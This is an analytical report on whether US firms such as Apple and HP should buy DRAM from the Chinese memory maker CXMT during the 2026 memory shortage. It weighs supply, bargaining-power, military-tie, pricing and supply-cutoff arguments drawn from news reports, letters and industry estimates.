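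Using CXMT chips only in products sold in China would reduce the damage from an import ban, but it would not help if CXMT could no longer make enough chips. Standard parts offer some protection in both cases because a manufacturer can qualify another company's version of the same chip in advance, although it would still have to find a supply of those chips during the shortage.

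## The case for allowing some purchases, and how far they would ease the shortage

The case for buying Chinese memory is strongest from a single company's point of view. A manufacturer short of memory could put CXMT's chips in some products and keep its other supply for the rest, without waiting for new factories to open.

It is much less clear that these purchases would ease the shortage as a whole. CXMT already sells everything it can make, at prices about as high as its rivals', so most of the chips a US company bought would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

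### What Apple wants

Apple first approached the Commerce Department in May 2026 or earlier, according to *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Apple asked for approval to buy CXMT's memory and for a guarantee that CXMT would stay off the Entity List. Apple does not need approval to buy standard chips, so it was probably trying to reduce the risk that the government would later oppose the purchases.

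Reports differ on which products Apple has in mind:

- In early July, Constantin (2026), in *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips*, reported that Apple was testing the chips for devices sold in China while lobbying for wider use.
- In late July, Hess (2026), in *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle*, described a plan covering all devices sold outside the United States.
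- In August, *Apple tests CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks amid shortage* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, again limited the plan to devices sold in China. It described the talks with CXMT as early.

Apple may have narrowed its request as opposition grew, or it may have wanted broad permission but started with tests for one market. A plan for all non-US devices would be much broader, because it would also cover Europe, Japan and India.

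Even if Apple used Chinese memory only in devices sold in China, its customers elsewhere could benefit. Evans (2026), in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory*, points out that China is Apple's second-biggest market, and that the memory Apple would otherwise have used there can go into devices for other countries. However, Apple might have to redesign parts of its products for China to fit CXMT's standard chips, according to the Journal's report.

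Micron opposes the plan. Hess reports that Apple and Micron have both lobbied the Trump administration, which has to choose between cheaper products and support for domestic chip production. In August, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sided against Apple.

### What the trade associations want

The nine associations that wrote to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries on 3 June 2026 did not ask for what Apple wants. Their letter, which the cable industry association NCTA published as *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026), does not mention China or CXMT. CSIS describes the signatories as representing consumer electronics sectors, but most of them represent broadband providers, telecoms suppliers, medical device makers, carmakers or retailers.

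The request in the letter closest to Apple's is to "ease constraints on alternative sourcing or product redesign." The letter's examples are faster approval for regulated products and allowance for hardware or software changes. These would help a medical device maker switch to any new supplier, including a Taiwanese one such as Nanya.

The associations' request about regulatory barriers covers production "in foreign jurisdictions" as well as at home. Read literally, that could include China, but they ask first for more capacity in the United States and allied countries, so they probably did not mean China.

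The letter is therefore better evidence of the harm from the shortage than of support for Chinese memory. The groups it mentions include small federal contractors, who may struggle to deliver what they have promised the government. CXMT could help them only until December 2027, when the Section 5949 ban starts.

### ChinaTalk's argument

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, makes a more detailed case in *Should the US Buy from CXMT?*, which appeared by the end of May 2026. It does not expect American companies to get many chips because, it says, orders from Chinese customers such as Xiaomi, Lenovo and Alibaba Cloud already take up all of CXMT's capacity. Some of these customers have long-term contracts, and CXMT has commercial and political reasons to look after the others. American buyers would probably get chips only for products they sell in China.

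ChinaTalk expects the main benefit to be bargaining power. A laptop maker that has already tested and accepted CXMT's chips can credibly threaten to buy fewer from Samsung. At the time, the three main suppliers were moving from fixed-price contracts to deals that let them adjust the price after delivery. ChinaTalk thinks competition from CXMT could bring back fixed prices, or at least lead the suppliers to accept somewhat lower margins.

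ChinaTalk estimates that allowing some purchases could make memory price increases 5 to 15 percent smaller. It does not show how it reached these numbers or make clear whether they are percentages of the increase or percentage points. Suppose prices would otherwise rise by 12 percent. If the increase itself shrank by 5 to 15 percent, prices would still rise by 10.2 to 11.4 percent, which is too small a change to make much difference to a laptop buyer. If the figures are percentage points, the result would be anywhere from a 7 percent rise to a 3 percent fall.

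ChinaTalk also argues that CXMT could help because of what its new factory will make. It expects the three main suppliers to use most of their new capacity, including Samsung's P4 and P5 factories, for HBM, while CXMT's new Shanghai factory will mostly make conventional DRAM. CXMT could therefore fill a gap until about 2028, when ChinaTalk expects the other companies' new factories to make CXMT's supply unnecessary.

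The third argument is that selling to Americans might slow China's progress in AI memory. CXMT planned to use about 20 percent of its capacity for HBM in 2026. Stacking chips is difficult, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 60 percent of CXMT's stacks would have to work before HBM became more profitable than conventional DRAM. By some estimates, CXMT will not pass 40 percent until the end of 2026. ChinaTalk suggests that sales to American companies could tempt CXMT to cut the HBM share to around 15 percent.

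This argument seems weaker than the other two. Conventional DRAM is already so profitable that CXMT has the same incentive without American customers. ChinaTalk also admits that more revenue could help CXMT pay for HBM development later.

The article is inconsistent about which policy is best. Its introduction says the United States should welcome Chinese memory for products sold in China. Its conclusion ranks this option below others, including one that would allow purchases now and shut CXMT out later. ChinaTalk suggests that a later ban could leave CXMT with debts and idle factories.

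A plan to shut CXMT out later would also undermine the bargaining power that ChinaTalk hopes for. If companies expected a ban in 2028, fewer would spend months testing CXMT's chips, and Samsung would have less reason to take seriously their threats to buy from CXMT. Apple has asked the government to promise not to impose a later ban.

### Purchases so far

Some PC makers have started buying Chinese memory chips before the government has decided about Apple. HP, Asus and Acer finished testing CXMT's DRAM around the middle of 2026 and now ship it in small volumes, according to TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*, which summarizes a Nikkei Asia report. The chips are in a few notebook models that the companies don't sell in the United States. HP is the most relevant example because it is American, while Asus and Acer are Taiwanese.

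The three companies have kept their purchases small mainly because they fear upsetting their existing suppliers. An executive at one PC company told Nikkei, "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment." Semafor also cites CXMT's place on the Pentagon's list as a reason for caution.

Dell's position is less clear. Akhter wrote in August that Dell, Apple and HP were evaluating CXMT's memory. Dell does not appear to have said publicly whether it will buy any, and evaluating the memory does not commit it to buying.

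Corsair, an American company that sells memory modules to people who build their own PCs, has gone further and is increasingly reliant on CXMT's chips, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown*. In May, Ray Wang of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that geopolitics would make US companies hesitant but that there was "definitely increasing interest" in CXMT.

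As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports that the administration has approved Apple's plan or that Apple has begun buying. In late August, the technology site Wccftech reported that approval would come after Chinese President Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in September. Micron's share price fell on the news. But Evans notes that the story relied heavily on a single social media post.

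TechSpot links to the account behind the post for its estimates of CXMT's output, so the writer may follow the company closely. But the post is weak evidence about a White House decision, especially as Lutnick had publicly opposed the purchases ten days earlier. Apple could buy small quantities of standard chips without announcing it, so the lack of reports does not prove that it has bought none.

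### How much DRAM CXMT makes

Estimates of CXMT's size differ partly because some count revenue and others count silicon wafers. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports the research firm Counterpoint's estimate that CXMT took 9 percent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. CXMT's own accounts support this figure, showing revenue of 118.7 billion yuan (roughly $17.6 billion) in a market that Counterpoint puts at about $200 billion.

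Reports differ on CXMT's share of the global DRAM market in the second quarter. *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (Chen, 2026), an article published on 4 August in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited a Counterpoint estimate of 7 percent. A month later, TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026) gave 10 percent, the figure Counterpoint also used in November. Counterpoint probably raised its estimate after seeing CXMT's actual revenue in the half-year results published in late August.

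CXMT's share is larger when measured in wafers than in revenue. ChinaTalk puts CXMT's capacity at 300,000 wafers a month, about 16 percent of the combined capacity of CXMT and the three main suppliers. The revenue share is lower because CXMT does not sell HBM in volume and because its older production processes fit fewer bits on a wafer.

TechSpot reports a Citrini Research forecast that CXMT's output will reach 350,000 to 375,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's capacity. TechSpot's headline greatly exaggerates CXMT's past growth by comparing a monthly figure for 2020 with a quarterly figure for 2025. CXMT grew sixfold over that period, from 40,000 wafers a month to 240,000.

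| Measure | Period | CXMT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of DRAM revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | 5% | Counterpoint, in 박 |
| Share of the DRAM market, early estimate | Second quarter of 2026 | 7% | Counterpoint, in Chen |
| Share of DRAM revenue, later estimate | Second quarter of 2026 | 10% | Counterpoint, in 박; TechNode |
| Share of DRAM revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | 9% | Counterpoint, in 박 |
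| Wafers a month | End of 2025 | 240,000 | TechSpot |
| Wafers a month, including HBM | First half of 2026 | 300,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Wafers a month, forecast | End of 2026 | 350,000–375,000 | Citrini, in TechSpot |
| Wafers a month, forecast | 2030 | Up to 950,000 | Citrini, in TechSpot |

CXMT is clearly adding chips to the market. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier. If its prices rose as much as the average for all DRAM, by a factor of about four and a half, its shipments grew by nearly 60 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because the price of conventional DRAM seems to have risen faster than that of HBM. But even half that growth would be well above the growth in total market shipments, which was only about 4 percent.

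This growth is the best evidence that CXMT can help with the shortage. However, it happened with very few American customers, and more orders would probably not speed it up. According to Citrini, CXMT now has enough money to expand, and its main problem is getting advanced chipmaking equipment. Shilov (2026) also reports in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* that limited access to this equipment is holding back the company's plans, which include a sixth large factory.

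ChinaTalk calculates that giving CXMT full access to American buyers could raise the supply of conventional DRAM by more than 25 percent. The estimate compares 240,000 wafers a month at CXMT, after subtracting HBM, with 957,000 at the three main suppliers. ChinaTalk calls the calculation naive. CXMT's chips are already part of the world's supply, so American companies would gain that much only if CXMT dropped all its other customers.

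Allowing some purchases is very unlikely to ease the shortage much. Yang (2026), in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full*, warned in August that CXMT could lack the capacity to supply what Apple wants, even with political approval. TechRadar's *SSD expert shares some worrying truths about Chinese chip makers* also describes the Chinese government as protective of domestic memory buyers. If the shortage got worse, foreign customers might be the first to lose their supply.

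### Price, quality and testing

Sources told Nikkei that CXMT's chips cost no less than Samsung's, according to TechRadar. CXMT's accounts are consistent with that claim, showing a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 89.5 percent in the third quarter. CXMT could halve its prices and still have a gross margin of about 79 percent, but it has no reason to do so while it can sell every chip at the current price. Wccftech's *Can Chinese Memory Save Us From the Ongoing RAM Shortages?* also argues that consumers are wrong to expect cheap modules from Chinese makers.

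PC makers also cannot book CXMT's chips beyond the current quarter. A company that plans to sell the same laptop for a year would have to find three more quarters' supply later, at unknown prices.

CXMT's memory is probably good enough for many ordinary products. HP's decision to ship it is good evidence that it works in at least some laptops. ChinaTalk says that CXMT's production process is at least three generations behind those of its main rivals, and that the company will struggle to catch up because export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines. But a chip made with an older process can still meet the same public standard.

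Phones are more demanding because they need memory that uses little power. According to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026), published in August, CXMT had reportedly begun mass production of LPDDR6, the newest generation of low-power memory. If so, its products are closer to the leaders' than its production process would suggest. Apple has not published its test results, so it is unclear whether the chips meet its requirements for the iPhone.

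TechSpot says CXMT cannot yet make HBM or the fastest DDR5 modules. Neither limitation matters much to makers of routers or budget laptops.

Qualifying even a standard memory chip for use in a product takes months. The device maker has to check that signals pass reliably between the memory and the processor, that the chip does not overheat, and that the whole machine works. A PC maker that started in December 2026 might not ship products with the chip until mid-2027. Carmakers and medical device makers usually need longer, which is why the associations asked for faster approvals. CXMT would therefore help PC and phone makers first, although the associations were at least as concerned about cars and medical devices in their letter.

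### How many chips a purchase would free

Suppose a US firm needs 100 units of memory, 20 of them for products it sells in China, and buys all 100 from the three main suppliers. If it bought the 20 for China from CXMT instead, it would need only 80 from the other three, which would seem to leave 20 units for other buyers.

The number of units freed elsewhere depends on where CXMT gets the 20 units it sells. If it makes 20 more than it otherwise would, its existing customers lose nothing and 20 units become available elsewhere. If its output stays the same, it has to take the 20 units from existing customers, such as a Chinese phone maker, which will then try to buy from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron.

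The number of units freed is 20 minus however many the displaced customers buy from the three main suppliers. The table shows four possibilities.

| What happens | Extra units CXMT makes | Units displaced customers buy from the three main suppliers | Units displaced customers go without | Units freed for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT makes enough extra | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Displaced customers switch suppliers | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
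| Displaced customers go without | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| A mixture | 5 | 9 | 6 | 11 |

Only the first case frees all 20 units without making someone else worse off. In the third case, 20 units are also available to other buyers, but the world has no more memory than before, so the shortage has moved from the US firm and its competitors to companies in China.

The present situation probably lies between the second and third cases. CXMT is growing, but it would sell the additional chips anyway, so they count as extra only if the US firm's order caused CXMT to make them. CXMT's factories are full and equipment is hard to get, so a new order is unlikely to raise output much for at least the next year.

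It is harder to say how many displaced customers would switch suppliers and how many would go without. Chinese buyers do not have much memory to spare. Xiaomi, one of CXMT's customers, has cut its target for 2026 phone shipments more than once, according to TechRadar. A company in that position would probably try to replace the chips it lost but might not be able to outbid a cloud company for new ones.

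ChinaTalk argues that the United States gains some advantage when Chinese companies are short of memory. Phone makers that cannot get memory also order fewer processors from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which leaves SMIC with less money to develop advanced chips. But this argument is about competition with China, and it holds only to the extent that American purchases worsen the shortage there. Beijing would have good reason to intervene before the effect became large.

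The firm could still benefit in every case. If it could get only 85 of the 100 units it needed, 20 from CXMT would cover the gap and leave 5 to spare. So Apple and HP might want Chinese memory even if it did nothing for the wider market.

### Whether CXMT gives buyers bargaining power

ChinaTalk's main argument could hold even if a purchase freed no chips, because Samsung might lower its prices to keep a customer. PC makers' experience suggests that this effect is currently weak. HP, Asus and Acer have qualified CXMT's memory but are keeping their orders small to avoid annoying the three main suppliers, so a threat to switch to CXMT would not be very convincing.

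CXMT is also a poor alternative for a company that wants to negotiate a lower price. It charges as much as Samsung and will not commit to supply beyond the current quarter. Samsung could easily replace a lost order from a laptop maker with one from a cloud company, at least until demand from data centers slows.

Contract terms have improved for some buyers since ChinaTalk's article, because many long-term agreements now include price ceilings. But TrendForce does not mention competition from CXMT when it explains why price rises have slowed. The PC makers finished their tests only in the middle of the year, so any effect on their contracts may not be visible yet.

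HP, Asus and Acer presumably value the option of buying from CXMT, since they paid for months of testing and got no discount. A supply chain manager who works with HP and Asus told Nikkei that the companies did not want to neglect a potentially important source. The testing could pay off around 2028 if new factories open and suppliers have to compete for customers again, but by then prices would probably be falling even without CXMT.

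Small manufacturers would gain the least. Many of them cannot afford to test a new supplier's chips for months, and they buy too little to pressure Samsung into cutting prices. They would save money only if a large company such as Apple forced down prices for the whole market, and Apple would have no reason to share a discount it negotiated for itself.

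## The case for keeping Chinese memory out of American products

Buying Chinese memory could leave the United States worse off even if it helps Apple or HP. Opponents argue that the purchases would fund a company tied to China's military, that CXMT's state-backed expansion could later push prices below its rivals' costs, and that Beijing could withhold chips once American companies depended on them. The price argument seems the strongest, although it depends on what happens after the shortage ends.

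### What the opponents want

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in July 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026), they asked him to:

- strengthen the Entity List restrictions on YMTC and speed up a review to add CXMT
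- prohibit US companies from buying memory from either company for AI systems, data centers, federal IT or critical infrastructure
- work with South Korea, Japan and the European Union to keep both companies out of allied supply chains

The proposed prohibition is narrower than the ban on Chinese memory that Shilov describes. It would not stop Apple from putting a CXMT chip in a phone or HP from putting one in a home laptop. The two lawmakers say they are "alarmed" by Apple's plans, but they did not propose a specific rule against such purchases.

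Some senators want more. In July, seven from both parties wrote to Tim Cook asking Apple to keep CXMT and YMTC memory out of every product it sells worldwide. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the letter in *Shaheen, Banks, Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips*. Senator Cotton wants to keep CXMT out of the US market altogether, and on 12 November he asked Lutnick to deny it American technology, according to Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026). The same day, Shepardson (2026) reported in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* that a growing number of lawmakers were criticizing the administration for refusing to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies.

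Outside Congress, Akhter makes the most detailed case, and wants the Commerce Department to put CXMT on the Entity List and refuse Apple any assurances. Akhter is a lawyer at Microsoft but writes in a personal capacity, and acknowledges that Microsoft benefits from cheaper memory. Michael Sobolik, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would limit the Chinese companies' access to chipmaking tools. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation told The Wire China that he understood the temptation to buy but that profit should not come "at the expense of national security."

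### The evidence that CXMT has military ties

Moolenaar and Whitesides say that China's leading memory makers are "closely intertwined with the Chinese military" and that every American purchase would therefore subsidize the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The public evidence for CXMT's ties to the Chinese state is good, but the evidence for its ties to the PLA is much weaker.

The Pentagon's published case consists of one sentence in the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). That sentence lists only CXMT's affiliations with the industry ministry and the state-asset commission. Such affiliations can be enough to put a company on the 1260H List, because the legal definition of a "Chinese military company" includes companies affiliated with certain government bodies outside the military, according to the law firm Holland & Knight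 (2026).

A company can also qualify by contributing to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian industry to strengthen its armed forces. The Pentagon made this finding about Alibaba and Baidu, but not about CXMT. It based the Alibaba finding on an affiliation with the industry ministry. It alleges that CXMT is also affiliated with the ministry, but does not explain in the notice why it treated the two companies differently.

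Notebookcheck's *Pentagon faces CXMT lawsuit over 'incorrect' military label* says most companies on the list have a military-civil fusion finding as well as an affiliation. This may be overstated, because many large state-owned companies, such as China Telecom, lack a fusion finding, as CXMT does. But the Pentagon says the Chinese state owns those companies, while it alleges neither state ownership nor a link to the PLA for CXMT. The entry for the battery maker CATL lists similarly few grounds.

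Moolenaar and Whitesides therefore go beyond the Pentagon's published finding when they cite CXMT's role in military-civil fusion. Sobolik (2026) does the same in *The Trump Administration Strikes a Big Blow to China’s Chip Chain*.

The Pentagon may know more than it has published, since the law requires it to publish only the unclassified part of the list. In a separate lawsuit brought by YMTC, the Pentagon told the court that it had "substantial" evidence for listing the company because YMTC's products have military applications, according to Law360's *Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2026). That standard would cover almost any memory chip, because armies also use ordinary computers.

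CXMT denies any military tie in its lawsuit. Tom's Hardware thinks CXMT's memory can certainly be found in PLA systems, but points out that this would not make CXMT a direct supplier. Resellers can sell standard chips to anyone.

The biotech firm WuXi AppTec challenged its own listing, and in August 2026 a federal judge found all three of the Pentagon's stated reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). CXMT's case depends on different facts, so the ruling does not show that CXMT will win.

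A better version of the argument is about what CXMT may make in the future. In a May 2025 letter, four senators asked Lutnick to add CXMT to the Entity List because of its work on HBM (Office of Senator Schumer, 2025). They reasoned that Chinese HBM would support Chinese AI, which would support military modernization. They did not cite any sale to the military, and the argument does not need one, but it holds only if American money speeds up CXMT's work on HBM.

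### Whether American purchases would fund that work

At present, American purchases would probably add little to CXMT's income. CXMT can sell all its chips at about Samsung's prices, so an American order would mostly replace someone else's. If Apple bought $1 billion of memory that Xiaomi would otherwise have bought for the same price, CXMT would have no extra money to spend on HBM. Apple's bid might push the price up somewhat, but reports cited by Notebookcheck say only that Apple failed to get a discount.

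Akhter concedes that CXMT has no output to spare, which weakens his own funding argument. If that is right, CXMT does not need American customers to fill its factories.

The argument would be much stronger in a glut. CXMT might then be unable to sell the same $1 billion of chips to anyone else, or have to sell them at a loss, so Apple's order would help pay for new equipment. A company that qualifies CXMT's memory now will probably be able to buy it during a later glut. The opponents' concern is therefore a more reasonable objection to a lasting relationship than to a single purchase in 2026.

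### How a state-backed company could drive out its rivals

Akhter develops the argument about prices most fully and summarizes it as "capital is the attack vector." The argument does not depend on military ties or on anything being wrong with the chips.

A new leading-edge DRAM factory typically costs more than $10 billion, according to TrendForce. Once a company has built one, most of the money is gone whether or not the factory runs. Suppose a chip costs $3 to make, including the cost of the factory, but only $1 in materials, power and labor. If a glut pushes the price down to $2, the company loses $1 on each chip. It would lose more by shutting the factory, so it keeps producing, and the glut continues.

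Every DRAM maker loses money in such a downturn, but not all of them can afford to keep investing. A company that has to cut spending may be late with the next generation of chips, which leaves it with higher costs and a smaller market share when demand recovers. A company with state support could keep building through the downturn. It would only have to tolerate low prices for longer than its rivals, and would not need to undercut them at first.

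Akhter's history shows how harsh these downturns have been. Ten suppliers held about 80 percent of the DRAM market in 1995, and many of them, including IBM, NEC and Texas Instruments, have since left. The German maker Qimonda went into liquidation despite several government bailout packages. Japan's government put ¥30 billion into Elpida, which went bankrupt less than three years later.

These cases are weaker evidence against CXMT than Akhter suggests. Qimonda and Elpida failed before CXMT existed, in price wars that today's three main suppliers survived, and Micron later bought Elpida. Both companies had government help, so state money does not guarantee that a memory maker will survive. Any difference in China's case would have to come from the amount of money and the government's willingness to keep paying.

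CXMT's history is better evidence on that point. According to Akhter, private investors would not fund the company at first, so the city of Hefei did. CXMT lost $1.2 billion in 2024, even though memory prices were rising. The seven senators who wrote to Apple say that state-owned shareholders held over 35 percent of CXMT before it listed its shares, and that it became profitable only after the shortage began. Sobolik adds that CXMT and YMTC receive money from China's national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund.

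### CXMT's share listing and factory plans

CXMT now depends much less on the state for money. It originally sought 29.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion) from its Shanghai listing, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). According to Counterpoint Research (2026), it raised 57.9 billion yuan (about $8.55 billion) for new factories, a newer production process and HBM3, an older generation of HBM that CXMT is trying to master.

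CXMT's shares rose by more than 500 percent on their debut on 27 July. By the end of that week the company was worth about $523 billion, more than any other Chinese company, according to an article republished in the Office of Senator Banks' *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready* (2026). A higher share price would make it easier for CXMT to raise more cash, though it does not provide any by itself.

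The table shows how CXMT's capacity would grow if it carried out its plans. Counterpoint says capacity would double by 2030 and triple by 2035, so the figures for those years are two and three times Counterpoint's figure for mid-2026.

| Date | Wafers a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 320,000 | Counterpoint |
| End of 2026 | About 350,000 | Forecast, in TrendForce |
| 2027 | 420,000 | Counterpoint, with new factories in Shanghai, Beijing and Hefei |
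| 2030 | About 640,000 | Plan to double capacity |
| 2035 | About 960,000 | Plan to triple capacity |

CXMT is also discussing another factory in the Yizhuang district of Beijing, where it already makes DRAM. TrendForce says the planned size and cost are not public.

These plans are large, but they would not obviously let CXMT take over the market. SEMI, the chip industry's main trade association, expects memory makers' total output to grow by 19 percent a year. At that rate, total output would double in four years, so if CXMT's output also doubled by 2030, its share would stay about the same. CXMT could gain share by fitting more bits on each wafer, but its rivals will be improving their processes too.

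Counterpoint expects CXMT's share of DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to rise from about 9 percent in 2026 to 11 percent in 2028. That would still be below the 15 percent minimum that Counterpoint thinks a DRAM maker needs to survive in the long run. It bases that threshold on the Taiwanese makers that fell below it in 2008 and could not pay for their next factories.

The investor Dan Niles makes a more alarming forecast, that China as a whole will have 30 percent of the market by 2030. The headline of an article by Shilov wrongly presents that figure as CXMT's target. Counterpoint treats CXMT reaching 20 percent of bits and 15 percent of revenue by 2035 as a milestone to watch for.

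### Evidence from solar panels and displays

Opponents often say China has done this before. According to Shilov, Moolenaar and Whitesides point to solar panels, steel, telecoms equipment and electric vehicles. Sobolik cites Huawei's below-market prices for 5G equipment and says Micron officials warned members of Congress about a repeat of what happened with solar panels, lithium batteries and rare earth refining.

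These examples make the concern plausible because they show that state-backed Chinese companies can come to dominate an industry and that foreign rivals may not recover. But the opponents give no figures on how much of the fall in prices came from subsidies and how much from large factories, cheaper suppliers and better production methods. If CXMT won customers only by making memory more efficiently, Micron would still suffer, but the case for a ban would have to rest on dependence rather than unfair competition.

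Flat-panel displays are probably a closer comparison than solar panels. Like memory, they require expensive factories and go through gluts and shortages. Samsung stopped making LCD panels in 2022, after years of price competition from state-supported Chinese makers such as BOE. A wealthy Korean company may therefore leave a market rather than keep competing in it. Samsung could move to more advanced OLED screens, much as memory makers are now moving to HBM.

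Chinese display makers could buy most of the equipment they needed, but export controls keep CXMT from buying the most advanced lithography machines. This should keep its costs per bit above its rivals' and make a long price war more expensive for the Chinese government. Counterpoint sees a risk that the controls will backfire by pushing CXMT toward new designs, such as vertical transistors, that its rivals have less reason to adopt. But until CXMT makes such chips in volume, the controls look more like a handicap for CXMT than an advantage.

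Current prices do not show underpricing. Sobolik says that, "by some measures", the Chinese companies charge 15 percent less than their competitors, but the seven senators say that CXMT's prices are sometimes higher and that it has recently raised them for existing customers. The senators' account fits CXMT's profit margins better. It also weakens Goodrich's warning, which assumes that buyers will become dependent on "low-cost products".

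High prices in 2026 are not a complete reply, because the real test will come in the next downturn. If the forecasts of falling prices in 2028 are right, CXMT's new capacity could arrive at about the same time as its rivals' new factories. It would then matter a great deal whether CXMT cut its investment like a commercial company or kept expanding at a loss.

Even so, it is unclear how much difference American purchases would make to CXMT. The company has grown to its present size with almost no foreign customers. According to The Wire China, 97 percent of its 2025 revenue came from China and Hong Kong. Apple's approval could help it win other customers, and Akhter quotes a Citi analyst who called Apple's interest alone "a strong validation" of CXMT's reliability. But if American companies refused to buy, CXMT would still have its profits, its new capital and the Chinese market. Limits on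 chipmaking equipment would probably slow its expansion more than limits on American purchases would.

### Whether Beijing could withhold supply

China has used its control of important materials to put pressure on other countries. Sobolik cites Beijing's 2010 halt of rare earth exports to Japan during a territorial dispute, and its more recent export controls on gallium, germanium and other minerals that matter for defense. Sobolik writes that memory "could be next in line."

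Memory resembles rare earths only loosely. China mined nearly all of the world's supply in 2010, so Japan had few alternatives. But CXMT earns less than a tenth of world DRAM revenue, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make chips to the same public standards.

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, is a closer comparison. In October 2025, after the Dutch government intervened in the company's management, China blocked exports of the chips Nexperia packages at its Chinese plant. These are simple, cheap parts, but carmakers use them in large numbers and could not qualify replacements quickly. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries warned they might have to stop production. China began to allow some exports again in November.

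MERICS cites the episode to show how quickly supply can be disrupted. It advises European companies to build up stocks and keep Western chips "in rotation and certified" instead of switching whole product lines to Chinese memory. A US company could do the same to avoid the delay in qualifying replacements that made the Nexperia dispute so serious for carmakers.

However, the company would still have to find replacement chips during a shortage, and a stockpile is expensive to build while prices are at a record high. Beijing would therefore have the most leverage under the same conditions that are pushing companies toward CXMT.

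CXMT would also lose little if American customers were cut off while it sells almost everything in China. If CXMT came to rely on exports, Beijing would have more leverage over buyers, but using that leverage would do more damage to the company. For now, American companies buy so little from CXMT that losing the supply would be an inconvenience for HP and would hardly affect the US economy. The risk would grow if several large companies came to depend on CXMT at once, or if price wars had weakened its competitors before a cutoff.

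Akhter uses Apple's history to describe a slower kind of pressure. By 2015 Apple was investing $55 billion a year in its Chinese supply chain, and other countries became less and less competitive at assembling its products. Beijing won concessions from Apple without having to stop its production. Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-owned operator in 2018 and removed Western messaging apps from its Chinese app store in 2024.

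The comparison shows that dependence can give a government influence without an open threat. But Apple also made many of these concessions because it wanted to keep selling in China, and it would face that pressure even if it bought no chips from CXMT. A standard memory chip is also much easier to replace than a network of factories and millions of trained workers.

American companies also face a risk from Washington. Apple dropped its plan to buy flash memory from YMTC in 2022 after the United States put YMTC on the Entity List. For a company choosing a supplier at the end of 2026, a new US restriction on CXMT seems at least as likely to interrupt supply as a decision by Beijing.

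### What China-only sourcing would achieve

Using Chinese memory only in products sold in China does not address the concern about funding, because CXMT receives the same payment for a chip whether the finished phone goes to Shanghai or Chicago. Marco Rubio, then a senator, and three colleagues made this point about YMTC in 2022, objecting to a partnership "no matter the intended market", according to The Wire China. Only buying less from a company would reduce the American money it receives.

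The policy partly answers the argument about prices. It would limit how much memory an American company could buy from CXMT, which would matter most in a glut, when CXMT needed customers. It would not prevent Apple's approval from improving CXMT's reputation with other buyers. The seven senators also doubt that the limit would last, because once Apple has qualified a part, using it worldwide is "a single procurement decision away." Apple would still face the same political opposition, but the move is technically plausible because testing is the slow step, so a binding limit would be more convincing than a promise.

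Keeping Chinese memory out of American products does most to reduce the risk of losing supply. If a company buys 20 of its 100 units of memory from CXMT and uses them only in China, a cutoff puts only those 20 units at risk. The company could sell less in China without changing its American products. Beijing already has power over those Chinese sales, as it showed in 2023 when government agencies restricted the use of iPhones, so the purchases would not give it much more leverage.

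The company would be more exposed if it had used the memory saved in China to expand elsewhere. It would then have to choose which orders not to fill, or try to buy 20 more units when supply is short.

### The memory suppliers' case against intervention

The three main suppliers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make a separate argument through SEMI, which represents more than 3,000 companies in the chip supply chain. Deutscher (2026), in *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*, confirms that all three are members. SEMI wrote to four cabinet secretaries on 1 July 2026, about a month after the nine associations of memory buyers sent their own letter.

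SEMI's letter *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026) warns that interventions that distort prices or capacity decisions "risk prolonging the demand downturn." The wording is odd because the rest of the letter is about a surge in demand. The Next Web's *The chip industry has a warning for Trump* (2026) takes it to mean that intervention would deepen the shortage, which is probably what SEMI meant.

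The reasoning is sound for some policies. If the government capped memory prices, suppliers would expect to earn less from new factories and might build fewer. If it forced suppliers to sell chips to laptop makers, cloud companies might be less willing to sign the long contracts that help pay for expansion.

SEMI does not mention Chinese memory, however, so its letter is not direct evidence against buying from CXMT. Banning such purchases would itself intervene in the market by removing a supplier during a shortage. Micron, which opposes Apple's plan, would need a different argument, such as national security or unfair subsidies.

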